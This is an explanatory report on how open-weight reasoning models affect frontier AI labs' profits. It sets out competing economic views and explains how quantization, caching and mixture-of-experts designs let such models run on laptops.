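# Open-weight reasoning models on consumer hardware and the profits of frontier AI labs

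## What open-weight models are and how frontier labs earn money

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. They spend heavily on chips, data centres and research, expecting customers to pay for the result. Open-weight models have improved so much since early 2025 that some of those customers could instead download one for free and run it on a rented server or, for the smaller models, on their own laptop. How much of the labs' profit this puts at risk depends on what the open-weight models can do, what they cost to run and how the labs make their money.

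### Parameters, tokens and reasoning

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that formula. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay fixed. Anyone with the file of weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model.

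Running a finished model is called inference. The model produces text one token at a time, and a token is a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The program splits the prompt into tokens, combines them with the model's parameters in a long series of multiplications, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the computer needs. The number of active parameters, those used to compute each token, largely determines the speed. Many recent models have far fewer active parameters than total ones because they use a design called "mixture of experts".

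Labs also charge by the token, with separate prices per million input tokens (the prompt and any documents that come with it) and per million output tokens (the answer). Output costs more, mostly because a computer can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to produce the answer token by token, which ties up the hardware for longer. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the ratio of output price to input price at five to one for Anthropic's Opus model and six to one for OpenAI's Sol and Luna.

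This price gap matters most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers typically train them on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, and adjust the parameters to favour chains of steps that ended in a right answer. Reasoning this way improves results on hard problems but uses many more tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs a little over 2 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which labs bill as output, the same question costs about 15 cents.

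Users can often choose how much a model reasons. Qwen4-35B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has four settings, from "off" to "xhigh". For long tasks, its developers suggest allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that prepares compressed models for home use. That is the length of two or three novels, so inference speed matters a great deal on a slow machine.

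### Closed, open-weight and fully open-source models

People often say "open source" when they mean "open weight". Lambert (2026), a researcher who helps build open models, distinguishes the two in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*. An open-weight release contains the trained weights and little else. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models. A fully open-source release, such as the research institute Ai2's OLMo, adds the training data and code, so others can study how the model was made or rebuild it. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, are available only through their developers' products and paid APIs, or through cloud companies licensed to sell them.

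People disagree about which AI models count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the parameters, the code and all the training data they can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. OLMo passed the initiative's test and Llama 2 failed it. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that even this standard is too weak because it permits secret training data, which he considers a neural network's equivalent of source code. The Open Source Initiative answers that engineers who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data, and that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records. Few well-known models would meet the current definition. Mozilla's *The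 State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the required information about training data.

This dispute matters to scientists but much less to the labs' profits, because a company needs only the weights to run a model, adapt it and sell its output. The licence can still prevent this. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models under the standard MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow nearly any use, including resale. Other licences are more restrictive. According to Lambert, some models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, have licences that require a company selling inference to sign a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. The licence for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Courts have not yet ruled on most such terms, so nobody knows how well they would hold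 up.

### Three ways to use a model

The first way is to pay for a closed model. People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly usually pay a flat monthly subscription or use a free version. Businesses that build the model into their own software usually pay by the token through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Either way, the lab or a cloud company under licence runs the model in a data centre, and the lab earns money from the sale.

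The second is a hosted open model. Any company with suitable hardware can download the weights, subject to the licence, and sell the output by the token. Buyers use it much as they would a closed model, sending requests to a remote data centre and paying for the service. The developer may sell access too, but other companies can sell the same model without having paid to train it. Moonshot AI first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026, then released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hosted open models are already popular with developers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten models with the most token traffic in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. That count excludes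 everything customers buy directly from the labs.

The third way is for users to run the model on their own computers. They pay for the hardware and electricity rather than for each token, their data stay on their machines, and no company can withdraw the model or raise its price.

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. A developer who adopts an open model may therefore still be paying a lab, so adoption figures for open models overstate the sales that labs have lost.

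### Models that need a server and models that fit in a laptop

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but almost nobody has a home computer that can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the file is 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, a form of quantization, reduces the file to 1.4 terabytes. That is still eleven times the memory of a 128 GB laptop, which few people own. Kimi's size is not unusual among the strongest open models. The investor Tunguz noted that Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

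Laptop-class models are a different product, designed to run within 16 to 128 GB of memory. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced one of them, Qwen4-35B, on 4 December. It has 35 billion parameters, one eightieth of Kimi's total, and uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Its 4-bit versions take up 20.5 to 24.7 GB, depending on the compression method. Unsloth suggests starting with one of the smaller 4-bit versions on a device with 24 GB, and warns that long conversations need additional working memory.

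No single open model offers both the test scores of the trillion-parameter models and the price of running a model on a laptop, which is nothing apart from electricity. Arguments about open models and lab profits often combine the two anyway. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best open models for different hardware, using an index that combines several tests. The best model that would run on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it. The best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader.

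Very large open models running in data centres compete with labs for the business customers who buy tokens in bulk. Laptop models compete first for lighter work, some of which people now do on a subscription or a free plan. The mix of customers varies by lab. The investment firm InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI depends mainly on consumers.

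### How to read a lab's accounts

Frontier labs earn most of their revenue from tokens and subscriptions. Heavier use raises a lab's computing costs, but it brings in more money only when the customer pays by the token. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, and free users pay nothing.

The serving cost is what a lab spends, mainly on computing, to answer all these customers. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the serving cost. The lab has to pay for research, training the next model, and overheads such as sales staff and offices out of what is left. The remainder is the operating profit. Unlike serving, training costs the same whether a model ends up with a thousand customers or a hundred million.

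Suppose a hypothetical lab takes in $100 and spends $40 on serving, $50 on research and training, and $20 on overheads. Its gross margin is 60% and its operating loss is $10. If a fifth of its business, by revenue and by use, moves to open models, revenue falls to $80 and serving cost to $32. The gross margin stays at 60%, but the loss grows to $22. If the lab instead keeps every customer by cutting its prices by a fifth, revenue also falls to $80 but serving still costs $40, so the gross margin drops to 50% and the loss grows to $30. A lab can therefore lose a lot of business to open models without its gross margin changing, and cutting prices to keep all its customers can cost more than letting some of them go.

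Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, most of it from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The largest expense was $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure. The research firm Sacra points out that this figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue does not give a gross margin.

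Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter, about forty times the operating loss. Nearly all of the difference was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record the notes' rising value as a loss. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses press reports to show a similar gap at OpenAI in 2025, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The operating result is the better guide to whether selling models is profitable.

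### January 2025

Investors first became alarmed about open models on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1's release. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from, used only about $5.6 million of computing, excluding earlier research and experiments.

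Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training and running AI models, closed down 16.86% that Monday. It lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), a report by Investing.com. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19%, the US-listed shares of the chip manufacturer TSMC more than 15%, and TSMC's supplier ASML nearly 8%. Investors worried that if a little-known company could train a strong model so cheaply and give it away, the industry might not need all the data centres it was planning. Nvidia praised R1 and called it an example of "test time scaling", the practice of using more computing power on each answer, which would increase demand for chips.

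Shares in the labs' suppliers fell the most. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded at the time, so the day's prices reflected fears about chip spending more directly than fears about the labs' own margins.

Much stronger open models have followed R1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The research group Epoch AI, using a broader set of tests, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

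## Three views of what open models do to lab profits

Analysts disagree about how much a lead of about four months is worth to a frontier lab. In the price-cap view, it is worth little because an open model that is nearly as good limits what the lab can charge, even if few customers switch to it. In the catch-up view, the labs keep earning because the most valuable work keeps moving to the newest closed models, so open models always arrive late. In the split-market view, routine work will go to cheap or local models and hard work will stay with the labs. Analysts who hold this last view also expect total use to grow and some of the profit to move to companies that sell chips, hosting and finished software.

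Few writers hold only one of these views. Lambert, for example, argues for both the catch-up and split-market views, and he conceded part of the price-cap view in July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.

### Open models as a cap on prices

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, an industry newsletter, wrote that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". The claim follows from the choice a buyer faces. A company deciding whether to keep paying for a closed model considers what an open one would cost, how much better the closed model's answers are, and how much trouble it would be to switch. The most the lab can charge is the sum of these:

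highest price = price of the open model + value of the better answers + cost of switching

Suppose a retailer uses a closed model to sort customer complaints, and each sorted complaint saves 50 cents of staff time. An open model would do the job for 1 cent. The closed model makes fewer mistakes, which is worth another 2 cents, and switching would cost 1 cent per complaint. The lab can therefore charge at most 4 cents per complaint, although the work saves the retailer 50. If the lab keeps its price within that limit, the retailer stays and the open model gains no customer, so market shares would not show the open model's effect on the lab's revenue.

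Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* bases a similar argument on the economic theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a company with few competitors will price competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. Alderson expects that if the frontier labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a great many people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work. The labs know this, so they do not attempt such an increase.

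Alderson admits that the theory fits imperfectly. It assumes that a new competitor can get nearly all its money back if it leaves the market, but training a frontier model costs a very large sum that can't be recovered that way. This objection is weak for hosting companies, which download the weights for free and can rent the chips. It is much stronger for the companies that have to pay for training the next open model.

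Alderson also compares open models to generic drugs. Once a generic is on sale, the original manufacturer cuts its price and relies on newer treatments for its profits. Labs may be in a weaker position than drug companies, because patents give a drug company years to earn back its research spending, while a lab has only until competitors catch up.

How much revenue the cap affects depends on how many tasks open models can do well enough. Friedman, in *Closed Source vs Open Source AI*, describes a "good enough" line that rises every quarter. For tasks below it, open and closed models serve the buyer equally well, so each rise removes some customers' reason to pay extra. Friedman thinks that simple tasks fell below the line long ago, that the hardest remain above it, and that most of the money lies in the wide band between them. The argument depends on that last point, which Friedman calls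 "an assertion, not a measurement" because nobody has published figures on AI revenue by task difficulty.

Several others argue that buyers do not need the best model. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, expects AI to follow the path of business software, where the free operating system Linux displaced Sun's Solaris and open-source databases challenged Oracle's. MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Frank Nagle as saying that most organizations need not pay "six times as much" for a small improvement in performance. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, applies the argument to home hardware, citing a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 that runs on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Developers can also often change supplier without rewriting much software, because many companies sell models through nearly identical interfaces. Dubach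 expects standalone model companies' margins to shrink, and thinks that customer relationships, private business data and cloud infrastructure offer better protection than the model itself.

On the price-cap view, open models threaten the labs' survival because labs have to recover the cost of training. Competition among hosts, which have no training costs to recover, pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of serving it. A lab that matches that price has little left to pay for training, which it has to repeat for every new model. *The Rise of Open Weights*, by the software company Scott Logic, argues that open models may overtake the labs' business before the labs can profit from what they spent.

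Lambert concedes much of this. In *Kimi K3*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that strong open models "massively reduce the margin potential" of closed labs. He expects the labs to have less profit to put into the next model, and investors to value them lower, which will make raising money harder. As a result, progress at the frontier would slow. But Lambert doesn't think these effects will keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

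### Why the newest closed models may keep earning

The price cap is low only if the closed model's better answers are worth little. Holders of the catch-up view think those answers are worth a lot, and that the labs can keep them valuable by finding new work for their models. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects the best closed models to "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". For example, by the time an open model matches last winter's closed model at writing short programs, the labs may be selling agents that work on a whole codebase for hours, giving customers a new reason to pay.

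Lambert also expects many professionals to pay for the best tool available, because their time costs far more than the tool. Suppose one coding agent saves a programmer an hour a week more than a cheaper rival, and the programmer's time costs $100 an hour. The better agent is then worth about $430 more a month, several times the price of an ordinary AI subscription. Lambert wrote in June that he would pay $2,000 a month for the coding agents he uses (Interconnects, 2026). He compares this to buying an iPhone when a cheaper phone would do, except that the returns to quality are higher at work.

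He adds that people at work are buying more than a set of weights. A lab can design its model, agent software and data centres to fit one another, while an open model has to work with many companies' tools and chips. PitchBook puts more weight on switching costs. Its *Anthropic* (2026), a note on Anthropic's planned share sale, estimates that a lead on tests has a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs do not fade in the same way. Large companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their systems for testing software and proving compliance, and replacing the model alone would not undo that integration.

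Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, makes a different case for the labs, arguing that the cheapest tokens may not produce the cheapest answers. A company that serves an open model still pays for computing every time the model answers. Customers want a correct answer, and models differ in how many tokens they use to reach one. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and OpenAI charges $30 for Sol, so Kimi's price advantage on output disappears if it uses twice as many tokens. Thompson reports that it does use significantly more, and he concludes that tokens are not a commodity like oil or copper. These list prices include each seller's profit, so they don't show which company spends less to produce an answer.

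For the labs to stay ahead, copying has to remain slow or incomplete. Lambert thinks that developers of open models are very good at matching closed ones on established tests, but that the scores overstate how close they are. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he describes closed models as more reliable when one person keeps bringing them new kinds of problem, as office workers do with an assistant. Labs can also learn which tasks matter and where their models fail from the millions of people who work with their agents. Makers of open models have much less of this information.

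Lambert allows that open models might match closed ones if frontier progress stalled or training became a hundred times cheaper, but he considers both unlikely. Coding agents are his main evidence that customers will pay a premium, yet he expects open models to stay closest in coding, because so much code is public and a computer can check whether a program works. PitchBook sees a related risk in Anthropic's dependence on coding. The labs' best business today may be the one that open models can copy most easily, so the catch-up view depends on the labs moving into fields such as law and medicine, where data are harder to get.

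### SemiAnalysis on the pace of catching up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, examines both sides of this dispute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues start with the worry that open models might cap prices and turn AI models into a commodity, which they say would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". They take this worry seriously because, they say, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but newer open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its fortune from.

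They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed lab makes a discovery and jumps ahead, and competitors work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. Then the next discovery restarts the cycle. The team chose a set of tests for each era, combined the scores, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. They conclude that this time halves with each era. Their figures support this only loosely, with the time falling from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to between 4.8 and 6 months in the agent era, and three eras are a small sample for predicting a fourth.

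Cloutier and colleagues conclude that labs are hurt less than it first appears when open models copy each breakthrough twice as fast as the one before. Their measurements suggest one reason, which is that by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, customers are paying extra for a newer one. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average during the agent era, so they would have released about three more in the 4.8 months that the fastest open model took to catch up. The labs also earned the most in the era when open models caught up fastest. Anthropic's annualized revenue, a month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose by more than $65 billion after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025.

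SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on the combined score. They think this is partly because Anthropic's products are better and partly because developers can train models for the tests. That supports Lambert's point about hidden quality, although the preferences of one firm's staff are weak evidence about the market.

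### A market that splits

In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* (March 2026), Lambert suggests that the most successful open models will be complements to closed ones, not rivals for the same work as in the first two views. A complement makes another product more useful, as petrol does for cars. He imagines small open models, each trained to do one dull task very well, which a closed agent could call on as tools. A lawyer's agent might use a frontier model to plan a case and a small local one to pull dates out of ten thousand emails. Lambert thinks the small models could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper.

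Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a closed model costs $1 a step, or $100 in all. If small models take over 90 routine steps at 1 cent each, those steps cost 90 cents, the other 10 cost $10, and the customer pays $10.90, a saving of 89%. The lab's revenue from the job falls by 90%, so customers would have to run ten times as many jobs for the lab to earn what it did before. Small models therefore help a lab only if cheaper jobs bring in a lot of new work, or if the lab can charge more for the steps it keeps.

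Some people expect open models to lead to many new uses of AI. A Letter a Day, a newsletter, predicts a boom in small, specialized AI apps whose makers could afford an open model but not a closed one. A small clinic, for example, might use a local model to summarize notes that nobody would have paid a lab to summarize. The labs lose nothing from these uses because they never had the customers. The newsletter also says that the labs lose money on their heaviest subscribers.

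In the June essay in Interconnects, Lambert predicts that the open side of the market will become worth far more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic together. The two labs, probably with Google, would form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing today. Revenue from open models would be spread across many companies that host them, adapt them and build software around them. He expects competition to push prices down to commodity levels at each stage. If he is right, the hosts may sell enormous numbers of tokens without making much profit.

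It is therefore unclear who would profit most. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* names the suppliers of chips and other physical equipment, and the businesses that put models to work, where the hard part is reorganizing people and processes. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners* favours companies that adapt an open model to their own data and keep the result in house. It argues that the lasting advantage always lay in private data, never in the model. Companies that choose which model handles each request could also profit. Patience points out that Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude according to quality and cost, and that Microsoft has released a small model that does only this kind of routing. Patience thinks that companies that make this choice for their customers will own the relationship with them.

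Cheap hosted models need data-centre chips, so their growth helps Nvidia even when it hurts the labs. The benefit to chip makers is less clear when models run on laptops people already own, because those requests don't require new chips.

### Who benefits from which argument

Most of the people making these arguments have something to gain from them. Frontier labs have reason to emphasize the weaknesses and dangers of open models, especially Chinese ones. In July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia organized an open letter in defence of open weights. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after their absence had attracted attention. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that the rules Anthropic wanted would remove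 much of what makes open models good.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote after the Kimi K3 announcement that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress by reducing the money available for it. His job gives him an obvious interest in that argument, but Lambert, who has spent years advocating open models, agrees with it. Unlike Ball, Lambert does not see this as a bad thing, because he thinks slower progress at the frontier, and less power in the hands of a few labs, would give society more time to adapt.

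Nvidia's support for open models is commercial too. Lambert calls selling more chips the one great reason any company has for making its models open. Hosting companies gain when customers believe that open models are good enough. Chinese labs need to look close to the frontier to attract users and investors, and Lambert thinks this is why they concentrate slightly more on test scores. Lorica admits to a bias towards open source, and SemiAnalysis sells a financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert's prediction that open models will stay behind deserves some extra weight because he supports open models, but his case for small, specialized models does not, because he wants to build them.

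### The questions that divide the views

The disagreements come down to eight questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. What fits on a laptop? An open model that needs a server can limit the price of tokens, but it cannot give people a free alternative at home. The answer depends on how far developers can shrink a model before it gets noticeably worse.

2. Can rivals keep copying the labs' abilities? Lambert thinks that distillation is becoming less useful, because models now learn more from practising tasks than from imitating a stronger model's answers. If he is wrong, the labs pay for discoveries that everyone soon shares.

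3. How long is the lag? It sets the time that a lab has to earn extra from a new model before buyers can get something similar for less. Test scores may make it look shorter than customers find it.

4. How much everyday work can small models do? Friedman's argument needs the answer to be "most of the work that people pay for". The split-market view can survive a lower figure, as long as the remaining work is valuable enough to support the labs.

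5. What does it cost to run a model at home? Besides hardware and electricity, the cost includes the time that people spend waiting for answers and setting the model up.

6. How do prices respond? If the price-cap view is right, labs should cut the prices of models that open ones can match, even where they are losing few customers. If the catch-up view is right, they should be able to hold prices at the top. Some labs may be in a better position to cut than others: Alderson, in *The summer of open weights*, considered Anthropic the least able to compete on price because it was short of computing power.

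7. Will companies keep releasing strong open models? A price cap lasts only as long as somebody pays to train the next one. Alderson worries that licences are tightening, and Lambert predicted that Chinese labs would run into funding trouble before American ones, possibly by the end of 2026. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports the bank's view that Chinese labs could start charging cloud companies to host their models.

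8. Do frontier models earn back what they cost? A lab can have healthy margins on every token and still lose money if each model becomes outdated before it has paid for its training. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, doubts that sticky apps and good infrastructure could justify the lab startups' valuations on their own if Chinese open models kept pace. Investors such as Tunguz see a market in which closed models lead and open ones quickly copy them, and regard the labs' margins as the main thing still to be settled.

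## How a reasoning model is made to fit in a laptop

A reasoning model is useful on a laptop only if it fits in the laptop's memory and writes fast enough that people will wait for the answer. Two short calculations give a fair estimate of its memory use and speed. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, named for its 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, shows how developers deal with both limits.

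### How much memory a model needs

The weights of a model take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte is eight bits. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters takes 70 GB. At 4 bits it takes 17.5 GB, which a 32 GB laptop can hold.

Real files are somewhat larger. Owen (2026), in *Picking an MoE Model for a 24GB Mac with MLX*, lists a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen4's predecessor, at 20.4 GB, or about 4.7 bits per parameter. The extra space holds bookkeeping numbers that the compression needs and parameters kept at higher precision. These additions vary, so the label "4-bit" is only a rough guide to file size. Owen found two 4-bit versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, at 17.8 GB and 25.5 GB.

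The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens. For every token, each attention layer saves a "key", which later tokens compare themselves against, and a "value", the information they take if the key matches. Saving these lists in a cache means that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The size of the cache is

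cache in bytes = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

A hypothetical model with 40 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number needs about 164 KB of cache per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens would take 5.4 GB, and the 262,144 tokens of reasoning that Alibaba suggests allowing for long tasks would take 43 GB, far more than the compressed weights. Reasoning tokens take up cache space like any others, so a model that reasons at length needs more memory than one that answers immediately.

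Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) cites evaluations in which this preserved more than 99% of a model's accuracy, and uses it to run long prompts on graphics cards with 16 GB of memory. Those evaluations used general-knowledge questions and primary-school arithmetic, so they don't show whether accuracy holds up over a long chain of difficult reasoning.

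### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but 4 bits can represent only 16, so the software has to place the grid carefully. It divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, which is the distance between neighbouring points on the grid.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.49, −0.20, 0.12 and 0.03. The software divides the largest, 0.49, by 7 to get a scale of 0.07. It then divides each weight by the scale and stores the result as the nearest whole number: 7, −3, 2 and 0. When the model runs, the computer multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.49, −0.21, 0.14 and 0, so the largest weight is exact and the other three are slightly off.

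A single unusually large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If the 0.49 were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and the other three weights would come back as −0.30, 0 and 0. Small groups limit this damage because an outlier affects fewer weights. AxionML, which prepares compressed models for servers, uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights in its 4-bit version of an earlier 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scales add half a bit per weight, so the 17.5 GB of the simple sum becomes 19.7 GB.

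Errors in some weights do much more harm than errors in others. To find the sensitive ones, engineers run sample text through the model and see which weights affect its output most. One widely used method, AWQ, rescales the important weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. Engineers can also give sensitive parts more bits. Two such parts are the embedding, which turns tokens into numbers at the start, and the head, which turns numbers into token probabilities at the end. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of very low-bit reasoning models, cut these parts to 2 bits as well in two small models made with earlier methods, and the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell to 30.0% and 25.3%.

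Developers can do better if they continue training with the rounding in place, which is called quantization-aware training. At each step, the computer calculates an answer with the rounded weights, measures the error and uses it to adjust a full-precision copy, which it then rounds again. The weights gradually move to values that still work well after rounding. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) divides the process into two phases. The rounded model is first trained on about 94,000 mathematics problems, then with reinforcement learning, which favours the attempts that succeed. Developers can also improve the scales separately. In *ThinkBit*, a model with recalibrated scales scored 92.7% on MATH-500, compared with 90.5% for a model of the same file size that had only low-bit training.

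### What rounding does to reasoning

Reducing a reasoning model's precision to 8 bits generally preserves its accuracy. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ and models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Versions at 8 bits could match the originals, as could versions with 4-bit weights if the intermediate results passed between layers stayed at 16 bits. Accuracy dropped significantly at lower precision.

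Later work found that 4-bit weights can weaken a model's reasoning, and that the loss depends heavily on the model's size. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-30B usually lost less than 4 percentage points on reasoning tests, but Qwen3-4B's score fell sharply on the 2025 AIME problems. Scores on general tests barely changed in the same study, so they are a poor guide to how well a compressed model reasons. Knoop and Holtmann's estimate that a 4-bit format lowers quality by only 2 to 4% may not hold for reasoning, because they ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off.

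Some formats also round the intermediate results to 4 bits, which speeds up the arithmetic on recent chips but makes errors more likely. According to *CodeQuant2* (2026), earlier methods of this kind greatly lower the AIME scores of Qwen3 reasoning models. The paper's method loses less accuracy on mathematics and programming, though its advantage is smaller on Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning.

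*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* also reports that low-bit models often write more tokens to reach their answers, which accuracy scores don't measure. The extra tokens can cancel the speed gained by compression. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the data the computer reads for each token by a quarter, which could make the model a third faster. If it also wrote a third more tokens, the user would wait just as long for the answer.

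Losses grow at 3 bits, particularly on hard reasoning tasks, and at 2 bits the reasoning starts to break down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the full text of models' reasoning at 2 bits and found that they failed in two main ways. Some models could not find a path to the solution, and others failed to commit to an answer. The researchers used a common rounding method on models below 70 billion parameters and note that more advanced methods might avoid part of the damage.

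PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai models are an extreme case of compression. *ThinkBit* tested a 1.16 GB version, which at 1.13 bits per parameter implies about 8 billion parameters. It solved 77.8% of primary-school arithmetic problems and 71.8% of MATH-500, but only 12.6% of AIME problems. A version with about 1.7 billion parameters solved 0.7% of the AIME problems. A 1-bit model can therefore be useful for simple work, but it is a poor substitute for a reasoning model.

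Pruning, the other way to shrink a finished model, deletes weights instead of rounding them. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can remove whole experts, small networks that each process only some of the tokens. Cutting 8 billion of 35 billion parameters would reduce the 4-bit size from 17.5 GB to 13.5 GB. Owen mentions expert pruning as one way to fit a model of this size on a 24 GB Mac. The damage can be hard to spot because the model may do as well as before on ordinary text but badly on subjects that depended on the missing experts.

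### What limits the speed

To produce one token, the computer has to read all the active weights from memory. Chips can usually do the arithmetic faster than the memory can deliver the numbers, which gives a simple upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max chip has a memory bandwidth of up to 546 GB a second. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so one with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits reads 13.5 GB per token and can't generate more than about 40 tokens a second on that chip. A model with 3 billion active parameters reads only 1.5 GB per token, so it could generate up to about 364 tokens a second. On a cheaper laptop with the basic M4, which has a bandwidth of 120 GB a second, the dense model would generate at most 9 tokens a second and need about 19 minutes to write 10,000.

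Mixture of experts makes this difference possible. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the specifications from Alibaba's model card for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts, and a router picks the 8 that seem most suitable for each token. One further expert handles every token. If each expert has the usual three matrices of 2,048 by 512 numbers, the experts the router chooses from hold about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 1 billion of those. Adding the roughly 2.8 billion parameters that serve every token gives 3.8 billion active parameters. Hugging Face's launch post gives the same count, so the 3 billion in the model's name is low.

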